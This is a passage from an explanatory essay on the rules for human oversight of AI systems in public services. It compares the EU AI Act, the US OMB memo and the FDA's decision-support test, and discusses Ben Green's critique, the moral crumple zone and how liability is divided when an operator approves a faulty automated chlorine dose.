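A person's involvement sometimes takes a system out of the high-risk class. The draft exempts software that suggests where to station firefighters or flood defences before a probable emergency, because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm the suggestions. But software that flags life-threatening emergency calls stays high-risk even when the call-taker makes the decision. The examples for electricity grids are hard to reconcile, because software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions but not if it detects them for an operator to check.

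These exemptions create an odd incentive, because a supplier may avoid the duty to make human oversight effective by designing the system so that a person confirms its output. The supplier has to document why the system is exempt, but doesn't have to show that that person would notice a bad suggestion.

Several of the systems described so far seem to fall outside the high-risk class. The vaccine agent divides doses among clinics and doesn't judge whether any individual is entitled to one. The annex includes water supply but not flood defence, so it apparently wouldn't cover the Maeslant barrier even if the barrier's software counted as AI. Choosing which restaurants to inspect isn't listed either.

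The chlorine agent is probably high-risk, because it could count as a safety component of the water supply. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the definition of that term. It now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure endangers people or property. Software that serves only to optimise performance has no safety function. A supplier might therefore describe its chlorine agent as a way to save chemicals, but a faulty dose could still make people ill. The Commission published its draft examples before this definition became law. It intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide.

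### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| New designs for the listed uses, such as water supply and emergency calls | From 2 December 2027 |
| New designs in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
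| Older designs in private use | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older designs intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A design counts as older if the supplier sold the first unit before the duties began. A company that sells its first AI pressure sensor in November 2027 can keep selling identical sensors to private water companies for years without meeting Article 14. The rule is harder to apply to a language-model agent because the supplier may replace the underlying model every few months. Regulators will have to decide when a replacement counts as a significant change.

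Medical device makers may eventually face fewer separate duties. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply.

### Rules for American federal agencies

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Its agencies follow an April 2025 memo on "high-impact" AI from the White House budget office, OMB. The memo defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. It presumes AI is high-impact when the output is a principal basis for decisions in emergency services, patient diagnosis or the safety-critical functions of infrastructure. Human oversight doesn't exempt a system, although an agency can argue that the output wasn't a principal basis for the decision.

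Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system must review that assessment, and an official must then sign to accept the risk. Operators need regular training, and people affected by a decision should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Since April 2026 agencies have had to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet these standards. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk.

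According to a footnote in the memo, human approval would be impracticable for a safety mechanism that has to act immediately. By that reasoning, USGS would not need a person to approve each earthquake alert even if it used AI to detect shaking, but it would still have to decide who was accountable for false alerts. The memo doesn't bind cities, states or private utilities, so it would not have covered Flint's pipe replacement or Boston's restaurant inspections.

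### The FDA's test for medical software

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but only if clinicians can check its advice. The software must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

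The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. Hardian Health, a consultancy, notes in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that the guidance is more explicit than the 2022 version in allowing software to give a single recommendation. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the software should present relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown, so that clinicians can apply their own judgement. The FDA also says that software meant for patients or their caregivers can still be a medical device.

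The test concerns whether a clinician could review the advice, and it doesn't require evidence that clinicians catch errors. CORA displayed the passages behind its answers, which is the kind of transparency the test favours, but those passages did not reliably protect doctors from its mistakes. Software that passes the test is not regulated as a device, so the FDA may examine it less closely and rely instead on clinicians' review, which often misses errors.

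The World Health Organization has no binding rules on human oversight of automated agents, but it offers advice that governments can adopt. Its 2021 guidance on AI for health recommends "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help to evaluate a system and regulators establish points of human supervision before and after the algorithm runs.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

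In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that officials be free to override the machine, and some asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all of them assume people can correct algorithms, though people have not shown that they can. In his view, the rules then lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because an agency can defend a controversial algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

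Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process. For the vaccine department, this would mean measuring how many errors the pharmacist catches and introduces before promising families that a pharmacist checks every shipment. OMB's memo comes closer to this than Article 14 does because it requires testing and a signed acceptance of risk, but it requires tests of the AI, not of its reviewers.

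One reply is that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles a person might have, including slowing down a process, taking responsibility and protecting the dignity of those affected. A reviewer who catches few errors might still perform one of these other roles well.

Accountability is a good reason to have a person in charge, because an official can explain a decision in public and change the policy that led to it. But this works only if the official had real power over the outcome. A utility director who chose the chlorine agent had that power, but the operator on duty at 1:30 a.m. may not have.

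Appeals also need a person to hear them, and that person often has better information than a reviewer would have had. Someone refused home care can tell an official about a recent fall that the records omit. EU data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself such a decision when lenders relied heavily on it, so involving a person later in the process doesn't always avoid the rule.

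However, the possibility of appeal is a reason to have someone hear complaints after a decision, but not necessarily to have someone approve every decision first. An appeal also does little for a household that doesn't know why its water made people ill. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most of the listed high-risk uses, but not those in critical infrastructure.

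The best-supported reply is that reviewers have information the system lacks. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had heard the callers, and they followed faulty scores less often than correct ones. Before creating an approval step, an agency can ask what information the reviewer will have that the agent won't. If the pharmacist will see only the agent's figures, this reply gives little support for the step.

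Green's proposal has two drawbacks. A small department might have to plant errors for years to measure how many its reviewers catch. Agencies may also keep a worse procedure if they have to prove that a new system works but never test the old one. Sierra Leone, for example, would have kept its old spreadsheet by default. A sensible alternative is to let an institution prove that the whole procedure improves results, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did.

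### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed similarly protects the reputation of the system, and often of the company behind it. Passi and Singh warn that people who oversee AI agents can end up "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

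In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver could have braked and so had some power to prevent the harm. But the company had contributed to the failure, and only the driver faced criminal punishment.

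Who is to blame in the water operator's case depends on details that the approval log may leave out. The chlorine analyser has drifted, the agent proposes a lower dose, the operator approves it, and some customers fall ill. Suppose the screen showed only "Reduce chlorine dose? Yes/No", the utility had skipped the analyser's calibration to save money, and the operator was running two plants alone. Putting most of the blame on the operator would then be a clear case of the moral crumple zone.

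Now suppose the screen showed in red that the calibration was four months overdue, a test kit was on the desk, nothing else was urgent, and the operator had been trained to take a sample in this situation. An operator who approved the change without looking would deserve a real share of the blame.

Investigators could ask whether another competent operator with the same screen, time and authority would have caught the error. Tests with planted errors can help answer this. If the utility's operators catch only 30 per cent of similar mistakes, a miss is weak evidence of fault by the operator on duty and stronger evidence of fault by the managers, who knew the figure and still relied on the approval step.

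### Dividing the responsibility

Once its duties apply, the AI Act would place most of these failures with the developer or the utility:

| Failure | Who was best placed to prevent it | Relevant duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives no sign that a reading may be wrong | Developer | Let people detect anomalies |
| The screen hides the basis for the new dose | Developer | Let people interpret the output |
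| Nobody calibrates the analyser | Utility | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
| One tired operator covers two plants | Utility | Provide competent people with enough support |
| The operator ignores a clear warning despite having time to check | Operator | None for the individual |

An operator may still face discipline at work or lose a licence under other rules. The utility can also acquire the developer's duties, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system. OMB's memo also places responsibility above the operator, with the official who signs to accept the risk before any operator has approved anything.

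The AI Act provides for fines but doesn't settle who compensates the customers. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on liability for AI, so claims against a careless utility still depend mainly on national law. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the utility would usually pay even if the operator was at fault.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make claims against the developer easier. It treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The developer also can't reduce what it owes that person by showing that somebody else, such as the operator, contributed to the harm. The point at which an agent counts as defective is less clear. A court might find that the agent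 should have detected the drifting analyser, or that it worked as intended and the utility gave it bad data.

In the United States, liability claims depend largely on state law, and courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product. Fear of blame may affect how reviewers behave. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge an invented lawsuit against a radiologist. In the version about a missed brain bleed, 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved. The share was 50 per cent when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 73 per cent when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. When participants in that last case were also told that half of the AI's alerts were false, the share fell to 49 per cent.

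Real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. But a radiologist who expects such reactions has a reason to follow an alert even when it looks wrong. An employer that records how often its system raises false alarms would give reviewers some protection when they override an alert in good faith.
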